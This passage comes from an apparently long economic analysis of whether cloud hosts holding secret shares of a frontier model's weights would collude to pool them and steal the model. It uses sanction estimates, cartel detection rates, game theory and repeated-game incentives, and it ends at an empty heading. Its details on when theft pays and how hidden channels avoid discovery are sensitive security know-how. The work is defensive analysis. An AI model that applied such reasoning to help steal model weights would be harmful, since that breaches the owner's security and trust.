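The gap between the maximum and the actual penalty is even wider in criminal cases. When US prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC in 2018 with stealing memory-chip designs from Micron, they said it faced a fine of more than $20 billion. UMC pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2020 and paid $60 million. A company that took a frontier model might be punished more harshly, but an owner shouldn't count on the statutory maximum.

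Computer-crime law may not fit collusion well. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without permission, but a colluding host would be combining shares it held lawfully, perhaps entirely on its own machines. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access under the Act by misusing information they are entitled to access. The Act would apply more clearly if one host broke into another's computers to get its share, but then the second host would be a victim rather than a colluder.

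Privacy law would matter mainly if the collusion also exposed personal data, such as users' prompts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Microsoft's revenue was about $91 billion in the quarter to September 2026, judging by a filing reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). At that rate, its maximum fine would be nearly $15 billion. Actual penalties have been lower. Regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, a record at the time, and the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay $575 million in the settlement that Shamis and colleagues cite.

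Repairing the damage from an ordinary breach costs very little by comparison. In Sasha Romanosky's 2016 analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, which Maréchal and colleagues mention, the average cost was $6 million and the median was $170,000. Collusion could require a more expensive remedy. If a host had used the stolen weights to train its own models, a court might order it to delete both the weights and those models. The US Federal Trade Commission has required several companies to delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data. A rival developer that had to discard six months of research at $2.2 billion a month, the rate in the high estimate of W, would lose about $13 billion.

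### How the estimates compare with $50 billion

A large host would lose an estimated $12 billion to $117 billion in total. In the low estimate, a tenth of its cloud customers leave for three years, it pays about $1 billion in damages, and repairs cost almost nothing. In the high estimate, a quarter of its customers leave for five years, it pays the maximum damages and fines on a $10 billion gain, and it has to discard half a year of research.

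For a host worth $1.8 trillion, the share-price method gives a loss of $18 billion if shares fall 1% and $135 billion if they fall 7.5%, which broadly agrees with the other method. The example's $50 billion loss would be a 2.8% fall, about twice the average after a data breach. Doubling the average seems reasonable because collusion would be theft rather than an accident, although nobody has measured how much difference that makes for a cloud company.

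Smaller hosts have less to lose, because a company's shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, whatever damages a court awards. For a specialist host worth $10 billion, F can't exceed $10 billion, and an owner that assumed $50 billion would overestimate the deterrent at least fivefold. A host in financial trouble may have even less at stake.

### The owner's own hosting contracts

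F leaves out the owner's future business because that is a separate deterrent, which depends on how long the relationship would otherwise last. That business is still large enough to affect any estimate that starts from the share price. Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026 gives its minimum commitments to three cloud companies, and Sean spreads them evenly over the length of each contract. The totals for Google and Microsoft are higher than in the draft prospectus.

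| Host | Minimum commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

These contracts indicate how much business an owner of this size could withdraw. Anthropic's contract with Amazon accounts for about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog. Anthropic has to pay the minimum even if it uses less capacity, and it can cancel only if Amazon fails to fix a material breach. A theft of the weights would be hard to fix, since Amazon could not prove it had deleted every copy.

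Microsoft depends even more heavily on OpenAI. Bishop reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox that quarter.

If a host lost a contract like this, the fall in its share price would reflect the lost profit, so an owner that uses the whole fall as F and then counts the contract separately is counting the same profit twice. The host would also lose less than the contract's face value, because it saves the cost of providing the service and, while computing power is scarce, can rent the same processors to someone else.

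The owner might hesitate to leave as well. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). If Anthropic left, the cloud companies would also lose their fees on these sales, but Anthropic would have to find another way to reach the customers.

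### How a shareholding adds to the loss

Some hosts would also lose money because they own shares in the developer whose weights they stole. Lichtenberg reports, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic at the time of its public offering and Google held 13.4%. At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. If news of the theft cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose $16 billion on its shares and Google nearly $15 billion. This loss should be included in F if F is estimated by adding up separate costs, but not added again if F is estimated from a fall in the host's own share price, which already includes it.

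Part of the loss does not depend on getting caught. If a stolen copy takes customers from Anthropic, the host's stake loses value even if nobody learns why. This loss reduces the prize, so it deters even a host that is confident of avoiding detection.

Suppose Amazon and another host split a $20 billion prize equally. Amazon's $10 billion would be about 6% of the value of its Anthropic shares, so Amazon would be worse off if their price fell by more than that, even with no penalty. But Amazon bears only 14.6 cents of every dollar that Anthropic's shareholders lose, so the theft would have to cost those shareholders about 3.4 times the whole prize to cancel Amazon's half.

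Amazon's shareholding in Anthropic would not strongly deter a theft that only moved some customers from Anthropic to the hosts. In the middle estimate of W, the stolen copy brings in about $1.1 billion of revenue over six months. Even if Anthropic lost all of that revenue and it would have been pure profit, Amazon's share of the loss would be only about $160 million. The shareholding becomes a strong deterrent when the theft threatens Anthropic's lead over its competitors, on which much of its market value depends.

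Amazon's exposure may grow, because it also holds notes that it can exchange for Anthropic shares under certain conditions. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%. Amazon's loss on that stake would cancel its half of the prize if the theft cost Anthropic's shareholders only about 2.1 times the whole prize. But a host that planned to collude could sell its shares first, although suddenly selling more than $100 billion in shares would attract attention and lower the price.

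Loans to an AI developer have a weaker effect. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of rent for equipment, at 9% annual interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A host with a similar loan would lose money on it only if the theft left the developer unable to repay, while a shareholder loses from any fall in the developer's value.

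## When collusion pays in a single decision

A host that has estimated the prize and the sanction can weigh collusion as a gamble. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed crime this way, assuming that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in their costs and benefits. If an offender cares only about the average result, a penalty deters an offence when the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

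### Comparing the gain with the expected penalty

Suppose that t hosts pool their shares and divide the prize equally. Each gains W/t and has a probability p of losing F. By Becker's rule, collusion pays each member when

W/t > pF

In the example, each colluding host's expected loss pF is $7.5 billion. With 2-of-3, two hosts can collude and gain $10 billion each, so each nets an expected $2.5 billion. With 3-of-3, all three hosts have to take part and each gains only $6.67 billion, about $0.8 billion less than the expected loss, so collusion doesn't pay.

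Multiplying both sides by t gives W > tpF. The sanctions can therefore deter prizes of up to tpF, which is $15 billion when the theft takes two hosts and $22.5 billion when it takes three. Requiring a third host changes the answer only for prizes between these limits, which is a fairly narrow range. The example's prize of $20 billion falls within it, but the middle estimate of W, $2.3 billion, is below it, and the high estimate, $31 billion, is above it.

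The fees for honest hosting don't appear in the condition because a host collects them whether or not it colludes, unless the owner finds out and leaves. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes a different case, a lottery in which several parties jointly generate the winning number and receive part of the ticket money for doing so. If enough of them generate it before sales close, they know which ticket will win and can take the rest of the money too. The pot is fixed, so they gain only the part they wouldn't have received for honest work. Colluding hosts get the value of the weights in addition to their fees, so the whole of W/t counts as a gain.

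The condition also assumes a host is indifferent to risk, so a 15% chance of losing $50 billion is as bad as a 7.5% chance of losing $100 billion. According to Becker, an offender who dislikes risk would fear the second gamble more, while one who enjoys risk would fear the first more. In the US data on seven serious crimes that Becker cites, offenders responded more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which suggests they enjoyed risk. The board of a large cloud company is probably more cautious, so a very large sanction would deter it somewhat more than the condition implies.

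### The risk of a failed approach

The analysis so far has assumed that the hosts have already agreed to collude. *TEE-BFT* models the earlier stage, when a host decides whether to join without knowing what the others will do. Its authors work at Subzero Labs, a company in this business, so they have an interest in showing that spreading a secret over several cloud providers is safe. The paper is about hardware enclaves, but it assumes that any provider with physical access to an enclave can extract its secrets, so only the providers' incentives protect the system, as with secret shares.

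In the model, each member of a group has the same chance, q, of giving the group away, and one member's mistake exposes everyone. A group of m members escapes detection only if all of them do, so the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If two hosts have a 15% chance of detection, q is about 7.8%, and three hosts have a 21.6% chance. Adding a required host then reduces each member's gain and increases its risk. With 3-of-3, the expected loss per host would be $10.8 billion instead of $7.5 billion, while the gain would still be $6.67 billion.

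This may overstate the benefit of the third host, because the formula assumes the members' mistakes are independent. If the main risk were that customers recognise the stolen model, that risk would be about the same for three hosts as for two.

A host can also get caught before it has gained anything, because it has to approach the others first. The model assumes that an unsuccessful attempt is as likely to be detected as a group one member short of the threshold. With 2-of-3, a host that looks for a partner and doesn't find one has a 7.8% chance of losing $50 billion, which is an expected loss of $3.9 billion.

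The cost of failure makes each host's decision depend on what it expects from the others. If it expects them to refuse, it should refuse too, because a failed attempt loses money. If it expects them to join, it should join as long as successful collusion is profitable. With 2-of-3, there are two Nash equilibria, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does. With 3-of-3, only the first exists, because collusion loses money even when it succeeds.

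Shamis and colleagues assume that colluders lose the prize if they are caught, so each member of the pair expects to receive 85% of $10 billion, or $8.5 billion. Subtracting the expected sanction of $7.5 billion leaves $1 billion. A host that is unsure of the others should join only if it sees at least an 80% chance of finding a partner. If hosts could keep the copy after being caught, a 61% chance would be enough.

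The formula divides the prize among t hosts even when all n join, so it describes a group of exactly the required size better than one that includes every host. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the two colluders have no reason to invite the third host, which would add to their risk and want a share of the prize.

### Which equilibrium the hosts would reach

To choose between the two equilibria, Shamis and colleagues use a global game, in which each player has slightly different private information about the stakes. For instance, each host might have its own estimate of the prize and join only if that estimate exceeds a cutoff. They conclude that as the estimates become very accurate, hosts collude whenever it would be profitable for everybody to join. With the figures above, that means any prize over $17.6 billion.

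The conclusion in *TEE-BFT* doesn't follow from the theory it relies on, because it treats finding a partner as certain. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows that a player whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell how it ranks among the players. With three hosts, it is equally likely that neither, one or both of the others have higher estimates, so the host has a two-thirds chance of finding a partner. At that probability, joining breaks even when the prize is about $22.2 billion. The three hosts would therefore turn down a prize of $20 billion, even though two of them could profit from taking it. If they could keep the copy after discovery, the cutoff would fall to $18.9 billion and they would collude for the $20 billion.

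Morris and Shin's result holds only if the stakes can be high enough that a player would join even if nobody else did. With secret shares, a host that colludes alone gains nothing, so it is still an equilibrium for every host to refuse, however large the prize, and private information can't rule that equilibrium out.

Hosts that can talk to each other may not need to guess what the other will do. Morris and Shin describe a simple investment game in which players who can share their estimates reach the better outcome, as long as neither gains from luring the other into investing. Large cloud companies talk to each other regularly, so an owner should assume that they could agree to collude if both would gain. Their promises to collude would be less credible if one host could obtain the other's share without giving up its own.

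### The hosts with the least to lose

Hosts rarely have the same amount at stake. Colluders who can choose their partners will prefer the hosts with the smallest sanctions, who are easiest to persuade. *TEE-BFT* shows that if any group of the required size can profit, so can the group with the smallest sanctions. If that group splits the gains equally, the member with the largest sanction is the hardest to persuade.

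Suppose that hosts A, B and C have $117 billion, $50 billion and $10 billion to lose. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the cheapest pair to tempt is B and C, and B is harder to persuade. A's potential loss doesn't affect how large a prize would tempt them. If the owner replaced B with a host that also had only $10 billion to lose, each member of the cheapest pair would expect to lose $1.5 billion, and any prize above $3 billion would tempt them.

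Adding a very large company to two small hosts therefore gives the owner no protection unless the theft requires that company's share. With a 3-of-3 scheme, A would have to take part, and its expected loss of $17.6 billion would far exceed a third of the $20 billion. But the small hosts might offer A more than a third, so assuming an equal split can make the arrangement look safer than it is.

### How much value the sanctions can protect

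Shamis and colleagues also calculate how much value a system can protect before collusion becomes profitable. The expected prize for each member, after allowing for the chance of losing it, is (1 − p)W/t. Collusion doesn't pay if this is no more than pF. The paper then assumes that colluders can capture only a fraction β of the total value V that the system protects, so that W = βV. Substituting this and solving for V gives the largest safe value:

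V = tpF / ((1 − p)β)

The paper's main example uses five hosts, of which three are needed, with p = 0.15, F = $135 billion and β = 0.06. The numerator is 3 × 0.15 × $135 billion = $60.75 billion, and the denominator is 0.85 × 0.06 = 0.051. The result is about $1.19 trillion.

The figure is so large mostly because the paper assumes that colluders can extract only 6% of the value before somebody stops them. That may be reasonable for the kind of secret the paper considers, such as advance knowledge of stock market trades. About 5% of the US market's value changes hands each month, so thieves would need access for a long time to profit from much of it. The paper also tests other values of β, but none above 10%.

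Hosts that pool their shares copy the whole model at once. W already accounts for how quickly a copy goes out of date, so taking only 6% of W would account for that twice. Setting β to 1 instead of 0.06 lowers the bound from $1.19 trillion to about $71 billion.

The formula's other doubtful assumption is that a host loses the prize if it is caught. A host can't prove that it has deleted every copy, and its researchers can't forget what they learned. Becker's own formula fits this case better because it assumes a convicted offender pays the fine but keeps the gain. Removing the factor 1 − p leaves tpF, the limit derived earlier, and lowers the bound to about $61 billion. F already includes any loss from having to delete the host's own models, so subtracting that loss from the prize would count it twice.

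Both assumptions are more plausible for joint queries, which discovery would bring to an end.

The table shows how the bound changes as the assumptions move towards those of the 2-of-3 example. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Largest value the sanctions protect |
|---|---|
| Published example: three hosts needed, F = $135 billion, 6% of the value extractable | $1,190 billion |
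| The colluders take the whole value at once | $71 billion |
| They keep it after discovery | $61 billion |
| F is $50 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Two hosts are enough | $15 billion |

The published example is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own assumption about how companies differ, which is that the second-largest host would lose half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. If the largest of five hosts would lose $135 billion, the cheapest group of three consists of the third, fourth and fifth, whose sanctions are $45 billion, $34 billion and $27 billion. The relevant F is then $45 billion, which reduces the $1.19 trillion to about $400 billion and the $61 billion for weights that can't be recalled to about $20 billion, the size of the example's prize.

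### How likely discovery is

Becker pointed out that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very severely. An owner can't rely on this approach, because a host can't lose more than it is worth. Once F reaches that limit, only a higher chance of discovery can increase the expected penalty. In the 2-of-3 example, p would have to be at least 20% to deter collusion.

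Nobody has measured how often cloud companies get caught pooling shares. The 15% in *TEE-BFT* comes from research on price-fixing cartels, whose members also conspire in secret. Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated in *Price Fixing* that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. They inferred this from how long the conspiracies in Department of Justice cases had lasted, since shorter durations imply that cartels end at a higher rate.

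The earlier figure is only an upper limit on the chance of discovery, because a cartel can also end when its members fall out or the market changes. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, by Harrington and Wei, shows that data on duration can't separate these causes from discovery. If 15% of cartels end each year and 10% would have collapsed anyway, the annual chance of discovery is only about 5.6%. Using data on 224 US cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, Harrington and Wei estimate that 17% end each year for either reason. They add that many studies treat the earlier figure as the chance of getting caught, and admit that one of the two had made the same mistake.

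Later estimates vary, and most have a similar limitation. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal) repeated the US analysis for the European Union and found about 13% a year. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) found 10.7% for Spain and described it as an upper limit. It also reviews two studies that let the rate change over time, which found roughly 10% to 20% for the EU and 9% to 23% for the United States. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) estimates 18% to 31% for Peru, with a midpoint of 25%. If that midpoint applied to hosts, the expected loss would be $12.5 billion and even the 2-of-3 arrangement would be safe. At Spain's 10.7%, the expected loss would be $5.4 billion and collusion would pay under 3-of-3 as well.

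These are all annual rates, whereas p is the chance that a theft is ever discovered. A cartel has to keep prices high year after year, which takes new meetings and creates new evidence. Hosts need to exchange their shares only once, and after that the risk depends on how long they use the copy and how long the evidence survives. At 15% a year, the total risk would be 7.8% after six months and 28% after two years. It would pass the required 20% after about 16 months, or after almost four years at a rate of 5.6%. A copy loses most of its commercial value within six months, so hosts could stop using it while the risk was still low, although old messages and former employees could expose them later.

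The published bound of $1.19 trillion also mixes time periods, combining an annual chance of detection with the share of the market's value that changes hands in about five weeks. An annual risk of 15% is only 1.6% over five weeks, which would reduce the bound to roughly $110 billion even for stock-market secrets. Shamis and colleagues argue that detection could be more likely for enclaves than for cartels, since tampering with the hardware may leave physical traces. This doesn't help an owner that relies on secret shares alone, because a host can copy its share from its own disks without tampering with anything.

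The usual ways of finding cartels would also work less well against hosts. The OECD recommends that authorities analyse data on public contracts, encourage outside whistleblowers, and offer leniency to cartel members who confess. Price-fixing shows up in data because customers pay more, and Harrington and Wei note that suspicious price changes can prompt customers to complain. Pooling shares changes no prices, and the owner still has its own copy of the model, so nothing appears to be missing. The transfer itself could look like normal traffic between hosts. Whistleblowers could still expose the theft, but it might involve only a few engineers at each company. To get a colluder to confess, the owner would probably have to offer its own reward.

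If a stolen model turned up, the owner would still have to find out who took it. A host accused of running a copy could say it had only distilled the model, which would not require another host's share. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, any of three pairs of hosts could have rebuilt the weights, or a hacker could have taken them from the owner. Requiring all three shares makes it easier to identify which hosts colluded, because all three must have taken part if the copy came from pooled shares.

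There are reasons to expect a higher p than for a cartel. The owner of a frontier model has much more at stake than an ordinary customer and can pay for a long investigation. It also knows the model well enough to recognise unusual behaviour in a competitor's product. But a host that used the copy only for its own research would give the owner little to examine.

An owner should therefore check whether its arrangement still works if p is much lower than 15%. At 5%, the lowest value that Shamis and colleagues test, the expected loss in the example is $2.5 billion, so collusion would pay with 3-of-3 as well as 2-of-3. If p didn't rise with the size of the group, the theft would have to require eight hosts to bring each one's part of the $20 billion down to $2.5 billion.

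## When honest hosting pays over many years

Hosting fees dropped out of the single-decision condition because a host collects them whether or not it colludes. They matter once the owner can discover the collusion and switch to other hosts. A host that gets caught then incurs the sanction F and also loses the profit from every later year. Game theorists call this a repeated game because the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, and what each does now affects how the others treat it later.

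### What future business adds to the sanction

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar received one period later. If δ is 0.9 a year, a dollar due next year is worth 90 cents today and a dollar due in two years is worth 81 cents. A host that earns a profit of M from the owner every year, starting now and with no end in sight, has a stream worth

M + δM + δ²M + … = M/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.9 this is ten times M. If the owner leaves when it discovers the collusion, the host loses this amount as well as F, so honesty pays when

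W/t ≤ p(F + M/(1 − δ))

In the 2-of-3 example, each colluder gains $10 billion, so the amount in brackets must be at least $10 billion ÷ 0.15 = $66.7 billion. F provides $50 billion, and the other $16.7 billion has to come from future business, which requires M to be about $1.67 billion a year. In the 3-of-3 example, F alone is enough.

If the host could collect this year's profit before the owner left, the stream at risk would be worth nine times M, and M would have to be $1.85 billion. A host that badly needs cash cares less about later years. At δ = 0.5, the stream is worth only twice M, so M would have to be $8.3 billion.

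### Profit beyond the next best use

M is much smaller than the host's revenue from the owner. Klein and Leffler (1981) found, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, that when no court enforces a seller's promises, the fear of losing customers may not keep the seller honest, even if every customer learns of the cheating at once. The seller must also earn more than it could elsewhere, and this extra profit, added up over future years, must exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

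A host that could rent the same processors to another customer at the same price therefore has an M of zero, however large its contract. For M to reach $1.67 billion, Google would have to earn more from Anthropic than it would from another customer, by about 10% of its average yearly revenue from Anthropic. The figure is 15% for Amazon and 25% for Microsoft. These margins may not exist while computing power is scarce. If an owner of Anthropic's size deliberately paid them to three hosts, it would spend $5 billion a year. That is about an eighth of what Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI puts at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

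In Klein and Leffler's model, a higher price also makes cheating more tempting, because a dishonest seller can charge it for shoddy goods. A higher hosting fee doesn't make stealing weights more tempting, because the value of stolen weights doesn't depend on the fee. Klein and Leffler also point out that equipment a firm can't resell for what it cost acts as collateral. If a host had built a data centre for one owner and would lose $5 billion on it if that owner left, the M it needed would fall to $1.17 billion.

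In 1974, Becker and Stigler analysed the similar problem of paying police officers enough to refuse bribes. In the version taught in Olken's *Corruption Lecture* at MIT, an officer who is caught loses the bribe and the job, and must take the wage available elsewhere. The officer's pay must exceed that wage by (1 − p)/p times the bribe, which is 5.7 times the bribe at a 15% chance of detection and 19 times at 5%. Hosts would keep their copy even if caught, so their total loss must be a little larger, at 1/p times the gain. With p at 5%, M would have to be $15 billion a year, nearly all of Google's average revenue from its contract.

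Becker and Stigler suggested charging officers an entry fee equal to the extra pay they would later receive. An owner could likewise charge each host a fee for the contract and return the money by paying higher prices for hosting. Olken notes that an employer who has collected a large fee is tempted to fire people without cause. Similarly, an owner could avoid paying the higher prices by falsely accusing an honest host.

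### Leaving on suspicion

Future business deters collusion only if the owner could find out about it, because p multiplies M/(1 − δ) as well as F. But a colluding host may be more likely to lose the contract than to suffer F, since a court needs proof, whereas an owner might be free to leave on suspicion, at least when the contract comes up for renewal. Suppose the host still has a 15% chance of suffering F but a 30% chance of losing the contract. The expected sanction is $7.5 billion, so the expected loss of future business must make up the other $2.5 billion. At a probability of 30%, M needs to be only $0.83 billion.

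But honest hosts can look suspicious too. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels whose members can't observe each other's sales. When the market price falls, members can't tell whether someone has cheated or demand is weak. In the model, they respond to a low enough price by competing normally for a while, even though everyone may have kept the agreement. If they ignored low prices, members could profit by cheating.

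An owner that notices a competitor's model behaving like its own has the same difficulty, since the competitor may only have distilled it. Let a be the chance each year that an honest host loses its contract by mistake. Its future business is then worth M/(1 − δ(1 − a)). If a is 5%, that is 6.9 times M, compared with ten times M if there are no mistakes. If collusion adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the contract, the required M rises from $0.83 billion to $1.21 billion. That is still better for the owner than the original $1.67 billion, but the required M returns to that level if a reaches about 11%.

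Green and Porter's cartel limits the cost of mistakes by returning to cooperation after a time. This suits an owner less well, because suspending a host for one year would cost the host only M. M would have to be $8.3 billion for a one-year suspension to have the same effect as leaving for good.

### As the contract runs out

A host with only a few years left on its contract has less future business to lose by colluding. With T years remaining, that business is worth M(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), so the M needed to keep the host honest in the 2-of-3 example rises steeply as the contract nears its end.

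| Years of business left | Value today of $1 a year | M needed |
|---|---|---|
| No end | $10.00 | $1.67 billion |
| 10 | $6.51 | $2.56 billion |
| 5 | $4.10 | $4.07 billion |
| 3 | $2.71 | $6.15 billion |
| 1 | $1.00 | $16.7 billion |

A known end date can also remove the host's incentive to be honest in earlier years. Klein and Leffler reason that customers who know a firm's last year expect it to cheat then, so they won't pay extra for its promises. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An owner that expected a theft in the final year would likewise want to leave before it, which would make the previous year the final one. The argument fails if nobody knows when the relationship will end. If it had a 10% chance of ending each year for some unrelated reason, future business would be worth 5.3 times M,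 and an M of $3.2 billion would still keep the host honest.

People don't follow this reasoning as quickly as the theory implies. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When everyone knows which round is the last, the theory predicts betrayal from the first round. The participants instead learned to cooperate until a late round and then stop. That round slowly came earlier as they gained experience, but in longer games, first-round cooperation increased with experience. However, a cloud company's managers may think further ahead than the participants did, because its lawyers know exactly when its contracts expire.

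Retiring a model can have the same effect as ending a contract if the owner has no successor for the host to run. But the prize shrinks as a model ages, and once it falls to $15 billion, F alone is enough to deter two hosts. The riskiest time is therefore when a host with an expiring contract receives its share of a new model. An owner could renew the contract before handing over the share, or withhold part of the host's fees until the model is out of date. A host with an M of $1.67 billion and one year left would need another $15 billion at stake in this way.

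### When one leak keeps paying

A long time horizon can also favour collusion, because a stolen secret may pay the colluders year after year. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter such a theft. Its main case is a blockchain whose users encrypt their transactions until the order is fixed, so that no trader can see a large purchase coming and buy first. A committee holds shares of the decryption key. If enough members sell a trader the ability to decrypt early, the trader can keep reading transactions for as long as the key stays in use.

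The model divides time into rounds. For a coalition S that leaks in round t, the *reachability set* R_S(t) contains every round whose secrets the buyer can read as a result. If each round has its own key, the set contains only round t. If the key never changes, it contains round t and all later rounds. Let v_r(S) be what the coalition can earn from early access to round r. The value of the leak is then

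Λ_t(S) = the sum of δ^(r − t) × v_r(S) over all rounds r in R_S(t)

The coalition's total expected penalty, κ(S), may be a fine it is certain to pay or a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Lin and colleagues prove that the coalition is deterred if and only if κ(S) is at least Λ_t(S) for every round t.

The proof assumes that a leak is public and ends the members' role in the system, so a coalition can leak only once. However complicated the coalition's plan, its profit depends only on when it leaks, and leaking in round t gains it Λ_t(S) − κ(S). A profitable plan therefore exists if and only if this gain is positive in some round, in which case the coalition can behave honestly until that round and then leak.

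The penalty needed to deter a leak can be much larger when the key lasts longer. Suppose there are T rounds, each worth $1, with no discounting. A key that lasts throughout needs a penalty of $T, while a new key every round needs a penalty of only $1. T is the largest possible ratio between the two penalties. When the rounds never end, a permanent key worth v per round needs a penalty of v/(1 − δ), because the multiplier that made honest business valuable to a patient host also makes the leak valuable. In an example from Lin and colleagues, each round is worth $50,000 and δ is 0.95. An expected penalty of $200,000 would deter the sale of a four-round key, which is worth about $185,000, but a permanent key would need a penalty of $1 million.

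They also derive the smallest stake that each member must stand to lose, in expectation, if all stakes are equal. Let λ_m be the most that a coalition of m members can gain. When any k of the n members can leak, the smallest stake is the largest value of λ_m/m for m from k to n. The hardest coalition to deter has the highest gain per member, and it isn't always the smallest coalition.

For model weights, a larger group usually divides the same prize among more hosts, so the required stake is W/t, as in the single-decision condition. But if a third host's computing power raised the total prize from $20 billion to $33 billion, the required stake would rise from $10 billion to $11 billion.

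Honest hosting can also pay when stakes are unequal, provided every group that could steal the weights would lose at least as much as it gains. If three hosts have $117 billion, $50 billion and $10 billion to lose, the two with the least to lose face a combined expected loss of $9 billion, against a prize of $20 billion. Closing that gap would take another $7.3 billion a year in their combined future profit.

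### How the result applies to weights

A leaked blockchain key is valuable because it keeps exposing new secrets. Stolen weights are a single secret, but the hosts can use them in every period from the theft until the model is obsolete, and the owner can do nothing later to prevent it. The only relief for the owner is that each period of use is worth less than the one before.

If the yearly value of a copy fell 13-fold each year, as the price of a given level of AI performance does, its total value would be 1 + 1/13 + 1/169 + … = 13/12, or about 1.08 times the first year's value. The total would be about 1.45 times the first year's value if the decline were 3.2-fold a year, the slowest rate of price decline in *The Price of Progress*, and twice the first year's value if the yearly value only halved. A copy that works for ten years is therefore worth far less than ten times as much as one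 that works for a single year. The estimates of W already include the later periods, so multiplying them again would count those periods twice.

The gap is wider over shorter periods. With a 13-fold yearly decline, a copy's total value is 5.2 times what it yields in its first month, and with yearly halving, it is nearly 18 times. An owner that could make stolen weights useless after a month would remove most of their value to a thief. A blockchain can make a stolen key useless by changing it, but ordinary weights don't expire.

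Hosts can change their shares, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) introduced a way to replace shares regularly without changing the secret. The earlier line y = 42 + 30x gave hosts 1, 2 and 3 the shares 72, 1 and 31 on a 101-position clock. To refresh them, the hosts add the values of a second line that passes through zero, such as y = 20x. They add 20, 40 and 60 and now hold 92, 41 and 91. Hosts 1 and 2 can still recover the weight, because 2 × 92 − 41 = 143, which is 42 on the clock. But combining host 1's old share with host 2's new one gives 2 × 72 − 41 = 103, which is 2 on the clock instead of 42.

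Refreshing the shares stops a hacker who breaks into one host in January and another in June, but it doesn't stop two hosts that hold valid shares at the same time from choosing to pool them. Once they do, issuing new shares doesn't help, because the hosts already have the weights.

Refreshing also requires hosts to delete their old shares. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system for long-lived keys that can move a secret to a new group of servers with a different threshold. An owner could replace a host whose contract has ended in the same way, but only if enough of the old hosts erase their shares. If the departing host and one that stays both keep their old shares from the same period, they can rebuild the weights years later.

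Releasing a new model does more, since its weights are a new secret that the stolen copy doesn't contain. Lin and colleagues show that changing keys every few rounds limits how many rounds one leak can affect, as long as the leak doesn't include later keys. A new release is only partly equivalent to a key change, because the old weights still work and lose value only because customers prefer something better. If the owner made the new model by training the old one further, the old copy would also give a thief a head start on reproducing it.

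### If nobody notices the first theft

Lin and colleagues' theorem assumes that the leak becomes public and the leakers have to leave. This is reasonable when a trader's profits are visible on a blockchain, but hosts that pooled their shares would keep that secret. The theorem's penalty term can account for this if the fine is multiplied by the chance of detection. But colluding hosts that the owner doesn't suspect would also receive shares of its next model, so they could leak again. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that if leakers pay only one penalty and can keep leaking, changing the keys brings no benefit, and the penalty has to cover all later rounds.

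Over many years, a host's incentive to stay honest depends on whether each new theft brings a new risk of discovery. Suppose the owner releases a model every year, each worth $20 billion to two colluders. If each theft has its own 15% chance of discovery, the required M stays at $1.67 billion, because if stealing once is unprofitable, repeating it every year is too. But suppose the hosts set up a hidden channel that the owner has a 15% chance of discovering in the first year and no chance of discovering later. Each host then gains $10 billion at once and has an 85% chance of later gains with a present value of $90 billion. Its expected gain is $86.5 billion, and deterring it would require an M of about $53 billion a year, which is more than any host earns from one AI developer.

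The truth probably lies between these cases. Each exchange creates some new evidence, but hosts that have escaped detection once know their method works. An owner can make repeated theft riskier by changing the hosts' software, staff access and network links with every release, so that an old channel is less likely to still work.

Lin and colleagues also consider penalties that grow with use, such as a charge for every round in which the buyer reads secrets. For weights, the risk of discovery may grow in this way if customers can recognise a model that a host serves for years. But the hosts decide when to stop. If they stopped after six months, when the total chance of discovery is only 7.8%, M would have to be $7.8 billion.

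### Trust between the colluders

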